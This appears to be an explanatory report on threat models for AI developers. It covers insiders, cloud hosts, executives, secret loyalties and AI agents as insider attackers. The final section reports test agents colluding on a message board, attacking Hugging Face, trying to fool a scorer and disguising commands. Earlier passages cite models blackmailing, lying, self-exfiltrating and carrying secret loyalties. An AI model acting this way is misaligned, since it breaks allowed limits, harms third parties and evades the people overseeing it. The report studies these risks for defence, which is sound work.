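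Anthropic still has safeguards against these insiders, though its promise left them out. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), any employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. Limits on how fast data can leave the secure systems would slow a dishonest engineer as much as an outside hacker. In its announcement, Anthropic also said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

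However, the same announcement described ASL-3 as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". An engineer who steals the weights for money is a non-state attacker and, in the footnote's terms, a sophisticated one. Someone who read the announcement but not the footnote would reasonably think the protections were meant to stop that engineer.

### Greenblatt's criticism

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected the day after the announcement. Anthropic had called the change a "minor revision". Greenblatt doubted that, because the company had not explained what "systems that process model weights" meant or how many employees could access them. He thought the phrase might cover anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff.

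His most damaging point is that the exclusion weakens promises about attackers who are still in scope. Criminals often get in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. A defence that need not stop a dishonest engineer with access to the weights may not stop a gang with the engineer's password, yet Anthropic still promised to be highly protected against organised cybercrime. Anthropic could answer that some controls would stop the gang but not the engineer, such as a login that also requires a physical key. But a gang that has taken over the engineer's computer after the login looks much like the engineer, so an analyst who excludes a person should still keep that person's account in scope.

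Greenblatt also challenged the reasons for the change. He argued that even if weapons-makers were unlikely to steal a model, others might steal it because it was valuable, and it could then spread to people who would misuse it. A stolen model that can do a junior researcher's work would also let a less careful developer speed up its own research. He added that ASL-3 had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, including models far more capable than Opus 4.

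The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it. If the company changed the footnote because it couldn't meet the old standard, it might have been breaking its own policy before the change. Greenblatt also offered innocent explanations, for example that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was true.

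He did not think the immediate danger was great. He found the weaker standard defensible for the weapons threshold but much too weak for automated research, and said that other companies' security commitments were worse. He also credited Anthropic with publishing its changes, without which nobody could have argued with the exclusion. The published documents covered two of the four parts fairly well. The list of changes included the reasons, and the policy required Anthropic to re-approve its safeguards at least once a year. The documents described who was left out much less well, and six months later that question led to a longer dispute.

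### Habryka's argument about cloud hosts

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. His subject was the companies that host Claude: Amazon, Google and, from that month, Microsoft. All three also compete with Anthropic in AI. The argument has six steps:

1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for those of its hosts.
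2. The hosts run copies of Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at a host approved the theft, that company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could, for instance, alter the entry logs or redirect traffic to a different machine.
4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.
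5. None of the policy's exclusions applies. The host's people are not Anthropic's insiders. They also have no state backing and would not need previously unknown software flaws, so they don't belong with the ten or so most capable non-state groups.
6. So Anthropic had promised protection that it probably didn't have.

The second step draws on public announcements of where customers can use Claude, and seems safe to accept. The argument depends mostly on the fourth and fifth steps.

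Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He gave about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year. He also didn't think hosting the weights there was especially reckless. His concern was that a company could write a specific promise and then not keep it.

The six steps don't depend on a host wanting the weights, because the policy lists kinds of attacker regardless of motive, but people argued about motive anyway. Habryka imagined that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stealing Claude made this ten percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught was under 10%. The expected gain would then be 3% of the company's value, so the theft would be profitable unless getting caught cost Microsoft more than about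 30% of its value.

Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, replied that nobody would make the decision that way, because it would be a felony and executives would go to prison. He has a point about the calculation, since most of the gain would go to shareholders while the executive who gave the order would face prison. Habryka answered that executives do commit crimes under enough pressure, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

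### What Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, wrote that the company applied its ASL-3 protections without exception in every environment where it deployed its models, including the cloud. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. His reply answers a charge that Anthropic used weaker rules in the cloud, but it doesn't address Habryka's question of whether the rules would hold if a host's own executives were the attackers. According to Habryka, Clinton later told him briefly that the May change dealt with the concern.

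Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, at first gave the same answer, that the May change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported counting people outside a company as its insiders. He also said that his main worry at this level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and that theft by a host didn't increase that risk much.

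Habryka replied that all of the five to fifteen people he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, and would have guessed that the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people. He thought that including everyone at the hosts with access to the relevant systems would raise that to 2,000 or 3,000.

Karnofsky then said he had been thinking only of people with *authorised* access to the weights, and that the hosts had far fewer of them than Anthropic did. He had asked around but still wasn't sure why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights" instead, and the exchange ended with three readings of the sentence.

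| Who counts as a "sophisticated insider" | Host technicians without authorised access | Host executives |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people (Habryka) | In scope | In scope |
| Anyone with access to systems that process the weights (the footnote, read literally) | Out of scope | Out of scope, if they can get that access |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky) | In scope | Depends on whether the host has authorised them |

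In the field, "insider" usually has a broad meaning that includes a host's technicians. The policy's text supports Habryka's reading, because the footnote explains the words "internal employees" and a separate clause deals with partners' environments. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic also listed attacks on cloud providers among its attack vectors, under supply chains. That treats the host as a victim that someone else breaks into, and an analyst who has classified a company as a way in for attackers can easily forget to ask what the company itself might do.

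Under Karnofsky's reading, most host staff were in scope after all, so Anthropic had to show that it was highly protected against them. His impression was that it was, though he said that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls. Anthropic's public evidence is that it requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats. This requirement is useful against a rogue technician, but it relies on the host to police itself.

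### The hardware reply

Another commenter disputed the fourth step, arguing that standing next to a machine doesn't give anyone access to the data on it. The commenter's example was Amazon's Nitro System, specialised hardware designed so that no Amazon employee, however senior, can read a customer's data. The restrictions are built into the hardware, and no master account can override them. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. The commenter used Amazon as a stand-in for any competent cloud company.

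Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of breaking such protections. He cited one of Anthropic's own papers, on what a data centre would need to keep a model secret from whoever controls the hardware. Most of the measures it described were not yet standard practice, and he took the paper to imply that current data centres fell short. He guessed that a mildly sophisticated team with free access to a typical rack could extract the unencrypted weights.

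The hardware argument is strong against a single dishonest employee, the attacker that the quoted part of the NCC Group review addresses. It is weaker against the company that designs the hardware, writes its software and decides who may open the case. An executive who wanted the weights could order a change to the system, though that would involve more people and leave more evidence. The review covers Amazon's design, so it does not show how well Google's or Microsoft's would hold up.

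Habryka thought it 75% likely that a neutral judge would prefer his reading of "insider", and Karnofsky remained unconvinced, though not confident. Whether a host could extract the weights also remained unresolved, because the evidence is in private contracts and security reviews. ExampleCo's analyst could avoid the dispute over "insider" by listing the hosts by name. The threat model might include a technician acting alone but exclude theft ordered by the host's management, leaving only contracts and criminal law to protect against it.

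### What later versions of the policy did

Karnofsky told Habryka that he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the passage, and that he had come to doubt that so much specific detail was a good idea. The February 2026 rewrite is less specific. Anthropic explained that a fixed list of controls for future models was "overly rigid", and that it preferred to describe what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should address. The rewrite drops the footnote and the list of attackers in and out of scope. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections.

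Anthropic includes privileged insiders again at a higher threshold, for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. At that threshold, it recommends that all AI developers show that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's old policy had presented some recommendations of this kind as unilateral commitments. Anthropic now plans a narrower set of measures regardless of what its rivals do. It plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems.

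The new version also contains a conditional exclusion that could apply to the hosts. Developers would need security against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime covering the industry, so those bound by one would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft all came under such a regime, Anthropic could leave them out and say why, as long as the regime lasted. Until then, under this wording, they belong on the list if they are plausible thieves. Anthropic doesn't specify who would decide whether a regime is credible or an attacker plausible.

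The older wording was easier to check. Habryka could build his argument only because Anthropic had named corporate espionage teams in one line and defined its exclusions in another. A requirement to make "a strong argument" adapts better as models change, but it gives critics far fewer specific commitments to check. The new policy partly makes up for this by requiring regular risk reports on the company's threat models and safeguards, which outside experts will sometimes review.

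### The EU's requirement to name the attackers

European rules limit which attackers a developer can leave out. In July 2025, the EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic is among the companies that signed it. The safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires developers to set a *security goal* that specifies the attackers their safeguards are meant to stop. The goal must include insiders, outsiders not backed by a state, and any other attackers the developer should expect, given what its models can do now and are likely to be able to do soon.

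The developer then must choose safeguards that meet the goal. For insiders, the Code lists background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unpublished weights or could reasonably get it, training in how to recognise and report insider threats, and checks for tampering with the training data. It also treats the models as possible insider threats and calls for isolating them so they can't copy themselves out. A developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. None of this applies to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

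Unlike a company writing its own policy, a developer that signs the Code can't simply declare insiders out of scope. It has more freedom with foreign states, which the Code's goal doesn't name. To leave them out, the developer would have to maintain that it doesn't expect them to attack, which is hard for a leading AI company to defend.

The Code differs from a design basis threat in who describes the attackers. A nuclear regulator describes them in detail, including their weapons, and tests sites against that description. Under the Code, each developer writes its own description within the required categories, so two companies could both include insiders while one prepares for a careless intern and the other for a bribed administrator. The Code also leaves Habryka's question partly open, because its background checks cover a developer's employees and contractors, and a technician who works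 for its cloud host may be neither.

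## People with authority over the safeguards

Suppose ExampleCo requires two people to approve every export of the weights. The chief executive can still choose the approvers, tell them an export is urgent, and replace a head of security who objects. The administrator who runs the approval software can add a name to the list of approvers. Both are *privileged humans*, insiders with authority over the safeguards.

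People belong in this group if they have authority over the safeguards, whatever their rank. A junior technician who maintains the logging system is a privileged human. An owner who never visits the office may be one too, because enough votes would let them replace the chief executive. A senior scientist who can open every file but can't change the access rules is an ordinary insider.

Ordinary insider defences assume that somebody honest sits above the suspect.

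| Safeguard | What it does to an ordinary employee | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvals for an export | Stops them acting alone | The approvers can refuse and keep their jobs |
| Access logs | Record what they did | Whoever keeps the logs leaves them intact |
| Alerts on bulk copying | Bring in the security team | Nobody can tell the team to drop the matter |
| Disciplinary action | Removes them | The person who decides isn't the suspect |

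In *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain why these assumptions fail for senior leaders, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the review of their own conduct. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents. None of those cases involved AI, but they are reason enough to doubt that a company's leaders will always be honest. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about junior engineers who work directly on training, because their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

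A dishonest engineer may want a copy of the model to sell. A chief executive can already use the model, so the larger danger is that they will change how it behaves or use it for something the board, the staff or the law would forbid.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the most extreme version of this danger, a coup in which a small group or a single person uses AI to seize power over a country. The report identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and describes such AI as far beyond the systems of 2025.

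Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that leaders could direct AI systems more completely than they direct people, because a developer could train a whole AI workforce to obey one person without having to earn its loyalty. They don't expect this by default, since they think there will be pressure for AI systems to respect the law, but they worry about smaller concessions. In one of their examples, a company trains an AI system that does engineering to follow any legal instruction, and management rejects further ethical limits because they would slow the work. The system will then carry out legal orders that could help someone take power later. In another, an army deploys robots in a hurry without settling whether they should obey the law or the head of state when the two conflict.

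AI would also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a plotter needs. Even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who each have some power to refuse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an idea of how much work AI companies have already handed to AI. AI agents write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. The company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

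These figures come from the companies themselves and describe AI research, which is very different from the work of an army or a ministry, but they show that the number of people who see the work can fall quickly. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, and that these people are chief executives, chief scientists, other senior officers and safety committees. So the staff who might notice a bad order are leaving the process sooner than the leaders who could give one.

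The next claim is that few people will have access to the most powerful capabilities. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading AI companies, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could widen its lead over the rest. Access may also be limited within each company, because developers use new models internally for months before releasing them and may judge some abilities too dangerous to share even with most of their staff. According to Forethought, a chief executive could still demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, arguing that it would make them more productive or reduce legal risk. Exclusive access matters because rivals, courts and governments with comparable AI could use it to resist.

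Existing checks on power depend on people whom AI would replace. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can resign and engineers can go to the press. If AI does their work, the AI has to refuse in their place. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models from US and Chinese developers on requests for help in gaining power. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. They refused 13.8% when the target was one person and 41.3% when it was a whole society.

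The test shows that models can't be relied on to refuse as an unwilling colonel would. It doesn't show that they would assist with most coups, because the requests named no methods and some resembled ordinary ambition, like wanting a promotion that would displace a superior. Models might well refuse more often if a request mentioned troops or blackmail.

Each claim is plausible on its own, but a coup by a company's chief executive needs several conditions to hold at once. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario from a forecasting group, assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, that nobody else can reliably check those goals, and that one company has a commanding lead. The group admits that the first two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can inspect an AI's goals, the chief executive can't be sure that it is loyal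 either. The third matters because a plotter with close competitors has to get past their AI systems too.

### Secret loyalties

A *secret loyalty* is a disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance one actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who run, audit or use the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls that actor the *principal*, who might be a foreign state or an executive at the AI company. Secrecy could let a leader avoid the objections they would face if the AI openly obeyed them.

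Secret loyalties are easy to confuse with related problems. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears in response to a particular trigger. It can serve a secret loyalty, but a saboteur might also plant one just to cause damage. A model that acquires harmful goals by accident in training has no principal, because nobody chose those goals. An *overt loyalty* is disclosed, for example in a published rule that the model should favour its maker's products. The position paper leaves overt loyalties to governance, market pressure and public scrutiny, which may be able to deal with them. It argues that secret loyalties need technical defences because they are meant to escape that oversight.

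Researchers have trained simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and these loyalties escaped black-box audits. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that detection improved when auditors knew whom the model was loyal to but stayed low overall, while checks on the training data reliably found the planted examples. This is good evidence that testing a model from outside isn't enough, and that someone with access to the training data has a much better chance of detecting a secret loyalty.

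The other finding is that xAI's Grok 4 consulted the views of Elon Musk, who owns the company, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it hadn't intended this. The case shows that a widely used model can favour one person without telling its users. It doesn't establish a secret loyalty under the paper's definition, which requires intent, because nobody has shown that anyone planned it.

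Published experiments have given AI models loyalties that apply only in narrow circumstances. A model with a broader loyalty would look for opportunities to help its principal across many situations and choose its own methods, but such a model is still conjecture. Banerjee and Aarne regard it as the most severe long-term threat, but judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their surroundings to act this way. Forethought said in 2025 that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model would take a lot of technical work, and that somebody would probably notice. It expects both obstacles to shrink as AI takes over AI research. There is no public evidence that an executive has tried to insert a secret loyalty.

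Defenders have some advantages. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that every secret loyalty has a principal, so auditors can test for favouritism towards named people. The essay estimates that about 25 principals deserve high priority, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider. Two companies' models are also unlikely to be secretly loyal to the same person, so a government could have them check each other's work. The essay also suggests monitoring what people ask AI researchers to do, since a plotter would have to give the instruction at some point. That would work well against an engineer, but it works against a chief executive only if they can't exempt their own conversations.

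### Models without refusal training

AI companies train the models they sell to refuse some requests. They also keep internal versions without that training, often called *helpful-only* models. These are useful for, among other things, finding out what a model could do for an attacker who had bypassed its safeguards. But an employee who can use such a model in private can get capable help without the model refusing or any colleague knowing what they asked for.

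ExampleCo's threat model should treat the helpful-only model as a separate asset and list who can use it, who can see the records of that use, and who can grant exceptions. Forethought suggests allowing access only through a system that logs and monitors requests, or only with several people's permission. It also raises the possibility of never training such models. AI Futures Project would require every sufficiently powerful AI, including those used only inside the company, to follow the developer's published rules of behaviour.

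Banning these models would make some safety tests harder and wouldn't fully solve the problem, because researchers routinely train models further, and Forethought warns that this could also produce a model that ignores the original rules. Controls on the most sensitive uses seem more practical than a ban, if they also apply to executives.

### Where a bad decision becomes an attack

A chief executive who takes a terrible risk is not necessarily an attacker. A workable test for a threat model is whether someone knowingly uses their control over a safeguard to escape a limit that others have the right to impose. Motives are hard to establish in advance, but analysts can plan for concealment from the people entitled to object, and investigators can look for it afterwards.

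Suppose ExampleCo's chief executive wants to turn off the monitoring of internal AI agents because it slows research. The head of security objects. The chief executive passes the objection on to the board, which votes to turn off the monitoring and records its reasons. The decision may be bad and may harm people outside the company, but it isn't an attack. Regulators or shareholders can challenge it because they can find out who decided and why.

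The board's approval is a much weaker check if the chief executive didn't tell the directors about the objection, or if they all owe their seats to the chief executive. AI Futures Project describes a related case in which a model's rules leave it unclear whether the chief executive has final authority over the model. People who notice may be loyal to the chief executive or feel unable to do anything about it, so even a fairly open act can escape every real check.

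Suppose the chief executive asks an administrator to switch off the monitoring for a weekend and tell nobody. The threat model should treat this as an attack, even if the chief executive only wants to meet a deadline, because the analyst can't know the motive beforehand. An automatic notice to someone the chief executive can't dismiss covers both reckless and malicious requests.

If a court-approved order requires ExampleCo to give an intelligence agency its helpful-only model, the officials who receive it belong on the list of people who could misuse it, because they can use it without the company's safeguards. This is true even though the agency isn't attacking ExampleCo and ExampleCo isn't doing wrong by obeying. The analyst's level of concern should depend largely on who oversees these officials. A court that can refuse the order, or a legislative committee that sees how the agency uses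 the model, provides a check that is missing when a head of state issues a secret order. Forethought recommends writing limits on use into government contracts, because a government can't change those terms on its own.

The administrator who can delete logs has little status but could hide almost anything. Deleting old records under a published schedule is maintenance, but deleting the record of an export on the night it happened is probably an attack, or help with someone else's. ExampleCo can send a copy of each entry to a system that a different person controls, so that deleting the original no longer hides anything and ExampleCo doesn't need to judge the administrator's character.

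Sometimes it is unclear whether anyone made a decision. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and scored how favourably the models discussed them. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers more favourably than they discussed other companies, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such pattern. The effect was too small to notice in a single conversation.

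Finke and Casper don't know whether the companies intended this bias, caused it by accident or had no part in it. Without evidence that somebody chose the bias and hid it, an analyst should record it as a flaw in the models, not an attack. They also describe a case where the intention is clearer. xAI's head of engineering said that a change to Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, had told it to avoid sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Whether this was an attack would depend on whether the person who wrote the instruction had the authority to add it and whom they told.

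### Would executives really do this?

The evidence of motive is weak. AI Futures Project assumes a power-hungry chief executive and leaves readers to judge how plausible that is. Its members guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become a dictator is between 2% and 20%, if AI systems don't take over first. The wide range reflects how little anyone knows. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but military officers and politicians carried them out, so they are weak evidence about software executives.

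Forethought replies that many people may seize power only if an easy opportunity arises, so removing the opportunity would prevent most attempts. An analyst can also include executives in a threat model without believing that any of them want to be dictators, because misleading a regulator or hiding a failed safety test takes a much more ordinary motive. Some of the same controls help against these acts too. The probability estimates matter more for deciding how much to spend than for deciding whether to list the chief executive as a possible attacker, which costs nothing.

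Fear of prison may not deter people with authority over the safeguards, although some would say it is enough, as Max Hodak argued about theft by a cloud host. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies only where a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, nobody has tested it against an employee who subverted a model through access they were allowed to have. In the most extreme case, a successful plotter would have power over the prosecutors.

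The plotter's uncertainty about whether the AI is loyal may be a better deterrent. AI Futures Project notes that an AI loyal to the chief executive would look the same from outside as one that is pretending to be loyal and will turn on them later. This would alarm a cautious executive but might not alarm an overconfident one, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

Perhaps the most convincing objection to treating these people as attackers is that too many others would notice. This is largely right for now, as Forethought concedes, because training a leading model involves many staff and a strange instruction would raise questions. But witnesses help only if they understand what they see and can safely report it. Enron had thousands of employees, and its fraud still lasted for years. There are also fewer witnesses as AI agents do more of the work, so an analyst who relies on this objection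 should recount them every few months.

Executives may also object that these controls would make the company impossible to run. Forethought accepts that some of its proposals would reduce productivity or create legal risk, and warns that burdensome rules are easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. The pressure to loosen controls is already strong. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person.

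Restrictions on people with authority over the safeguards should cover only a few actions. ExampleCo could require the consent of two outside directors to switch off monitoring, to give anyone unrecorded use of a helpful-only model, or to depart from the approved process for training the next model. If there were five requests a month and each director spent an hour on each, they would spend ten hours a month in total. In an emergency, the chief executive could act before getting consent, and the system would notify the directors immediately.

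A determined leader could try to abolish these rules too. Forethought responds that contracts with governments and legal duties of disclosure are hard to remove unilaterally, and that people who benefit from a safeguard will resist its removal. This argument is persuasive where the safeguard already exists and other powerful people rely on it, but a rule that the chief executive introduced by email last month offers much less protection.

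### Who writes the list

ExampleCo's analyst reports to the head of security, who reports to the chief executive. The chief executive approves the threat model and pays for the safeguards. The analyst therefore has an obvious reason not to list the chief executive as an attacker, and may never consciously consider it. People who write a threat model for a client tend to see the system as the client does, with the client inside the trust boundary and the dangers outside. As a result, an attacker is left out without anyone having to give a reason.

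Not every company does this. Anthropic, for example, has recommended that developers plan for a malicious chief executive. But making that recommendation is easier than letting someone test whether a particular chief executive could get past the controls.

An experiment with AI advisers suggests how much a reporting line can matter. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models how much a fictional company should cut from its research or marketing budget. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million, and a cut would raise that income at the expense of long-term value. In some trials the company was already on course to reach the target, and in others it would narrowly miss without a cut. Two sentences in the instructions told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

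When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with 3.5% for those reporting to the board and 4.3% for those reporting to the auditor. When the decision couldn't affect the bonus, it made no detectable difference whom the models reported to.

The effect is modest. The difference between the chief executive and the auditor alone fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but the difference between the chief executive and the board and auditor combined met it. Three of the eight models showed no significant effect, and some of the eight were small or older systems, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini. The experiment provides no direct evidence about human analysts, but it is relevant to any company that uses AI to draft its threat models. A generic disclosure of the conflict didn't eliminate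 the effect, which suggests that a declaration of interests won't be enough.

An independent owner of the threat model could change this. Suppose ExampleCo's outside directors appoint the owner, set the budget, and are the only people who can dismiss the owner. The owner could then add the chief executive, the controlling shareholder and the log administrator to the list of possible attackers without asking any of them. The owner could also order a test that Forethought proposes and that management is unlikely to commission. In this test, a red team tries under realistic conditions to get unauthorised access to a helpful-only model and to plant a secret loyalty, to see whether the controls catch it. The owner might bring in outside reviewers for parts of this work.

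Management would still have a say. The head of security knows the systems best and can point out when a proposed control would break something. The chief executive could exclude an attacker from the threat model by giving the directors a written reason, as with any other exclusion.

Independence seems to have limits, since in the experiment the models that reported to the board or the auditor also favoured cuts when the bonus was at stake. Directors may be friends of the chief executive, and a founder who controls most of the votes can replace them. In such a company, only an outsider, such as a regulator or a government customer, can hold the threat model independently. The new owner of the threat model also knows where every safeguard is weak and has some control over which ones the company tests, so ExampleCo should add them to its list of privileged humans and have someone else write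 that entry.

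## AI systems as attackers

Every attacker on ExampleCo's list so far is a person. The company also runs several hundred copies of its own model as agents, which write code, launch experiments and search internal documents using credentials it gave them. If one of these agents copied the weights to an outside server, the analyst could classify the agent as a tool, a fault or an attacker.

The right defence depends on whether a threat model treats an AI system as a tool, a fault or an attacker. A tool does what its user wants, so the defence should concentrate on the user. A fault serves nobody's purpose and stays fixed once an engineer repairs it. An attacker pursues a goal and looks for another route when a safeguard blocks one, which NIST calls threat shifting. An AI agent belongs on the list of attackers if it does this when nobody has told it to.

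### The case for treating agents as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026), a memo from Apollo Research, starts from a US government definition of an insider as someone who uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. This definition doesn't require malice, and an AI agent with credentials can meet it. AI models now run on the US military's classified networks. In experiments, models have blackmailed people, sabotaged work, lied to their overseers and tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues accept that behaviour in tests designed to provoke it doesn't show what a model will do in ordinary use.

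Most US rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so a security programme can monitor every employee and ignore an AI agent that reads the same files. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) would close this gap by defining an insider as an "entity", rather than a "person", that betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Martin used to run CPNI, the British authority whose guide to insider risk supplied the test of intent, capability and opportunity.

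They would describe human and AI insiders by the same characteristics, including how deliberate the harm is, how much an outsider directs it and how well the insider hides it. They also ask when the tendency to cause harm began. An agent may develop it in training, or later as well-meaning developers keep editing its instructions.

The word "unwittingly" makes the definition very easy to meet. A backup script with an administrator's password would also qualify, since it could wipe a database by mistake. So the definition is a good reason to count agents as insiders, but it doesn't show that they can be attackers, who cause harm on purpose.

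### Where the comparison with staff breaks down

Several of the usual defences against insiders depend on the insider being human, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders.

Vetting a person covers their criminal record, debts and associates. Martin and Mercer suggest the nearest equivalents for a model are its published test results and training data. A developer can also test a model with thousands of invented temptations, more than any job applicant would accept. But the results may not hold when the model's instructions or tools change. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during one hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. ExampleCo therefore has to vet each model together with the instructions, tools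 and access it will have.

Deterrence mostly fails against AI agents. In the cost-benefit test, an engineer who sells the weights risks prison and a lost career, but an agent faces neither risk. Martin and Mercer would aim deterrence at the outsiders who might tamper with an agent. The law could also deter the developer, but Mishcon de Reya's lawyers note in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that a break-in that would probably be illegal for a person is harder to prosecute when no individual directed it.

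Motive also gives less warning with AI agents than with employees. Managers can watch employees for resentment or sudden wealth, but an agent may do harm just by pursuing its assigned task too far. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes a rogue agent as one that may use methods beyond its authorised scope. Agents also work much faster than people and can keep working overnight.

The biggest difference is that an agent has copies. Suppose any one approver at ExampleCo has a 1% chance of approving a theft. Two people who judge independently would both approve about one theft in 10,000, but two copies of the same model might both approve nearly one in 100, because whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other.

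### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without open access to the internet.

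Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other on an internal service. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its production systems.

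Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said that an autonomous AI system had carried it out, but it didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. In the meantime, according to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, Hugging Face believed it was under criminal attack. It called the police, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, though it would have needed to rebuild the machines and replace the credentials whoever the attacker was.

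The usual questions about access, capability and intent help classify the agents. They were insiders at OpenAI, which let them install software packages through the service they misused. They were outsiders to Hugging Face and got in partly with login credentials that users had exposed online. They were clearly capable, since they found previously unknown flaws and were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines about 30 hours after finding those credentials.

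Intent is harder to establish. METR had AI tools classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and a single agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the test's scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
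| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents had worked out how to generate correct answers within hours of setting up the board. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating, so they looked for details of how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. They attacked because of a mistaken belief, like the engineer who underestimates the chance of getting caught.

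Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. At least 96 agents disguised commands in their own records, though the examples METR found were small experiments. These agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR found little sign of attempts to deceive people.

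The evidence about conduct is better than the evidence about motives. METR had the message board itself and about 1,300 records of agents' work. Martin and Mercer warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the material, and caught it describing a malicious act too charitably. METR had no time to check the motive classifications closely. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report.

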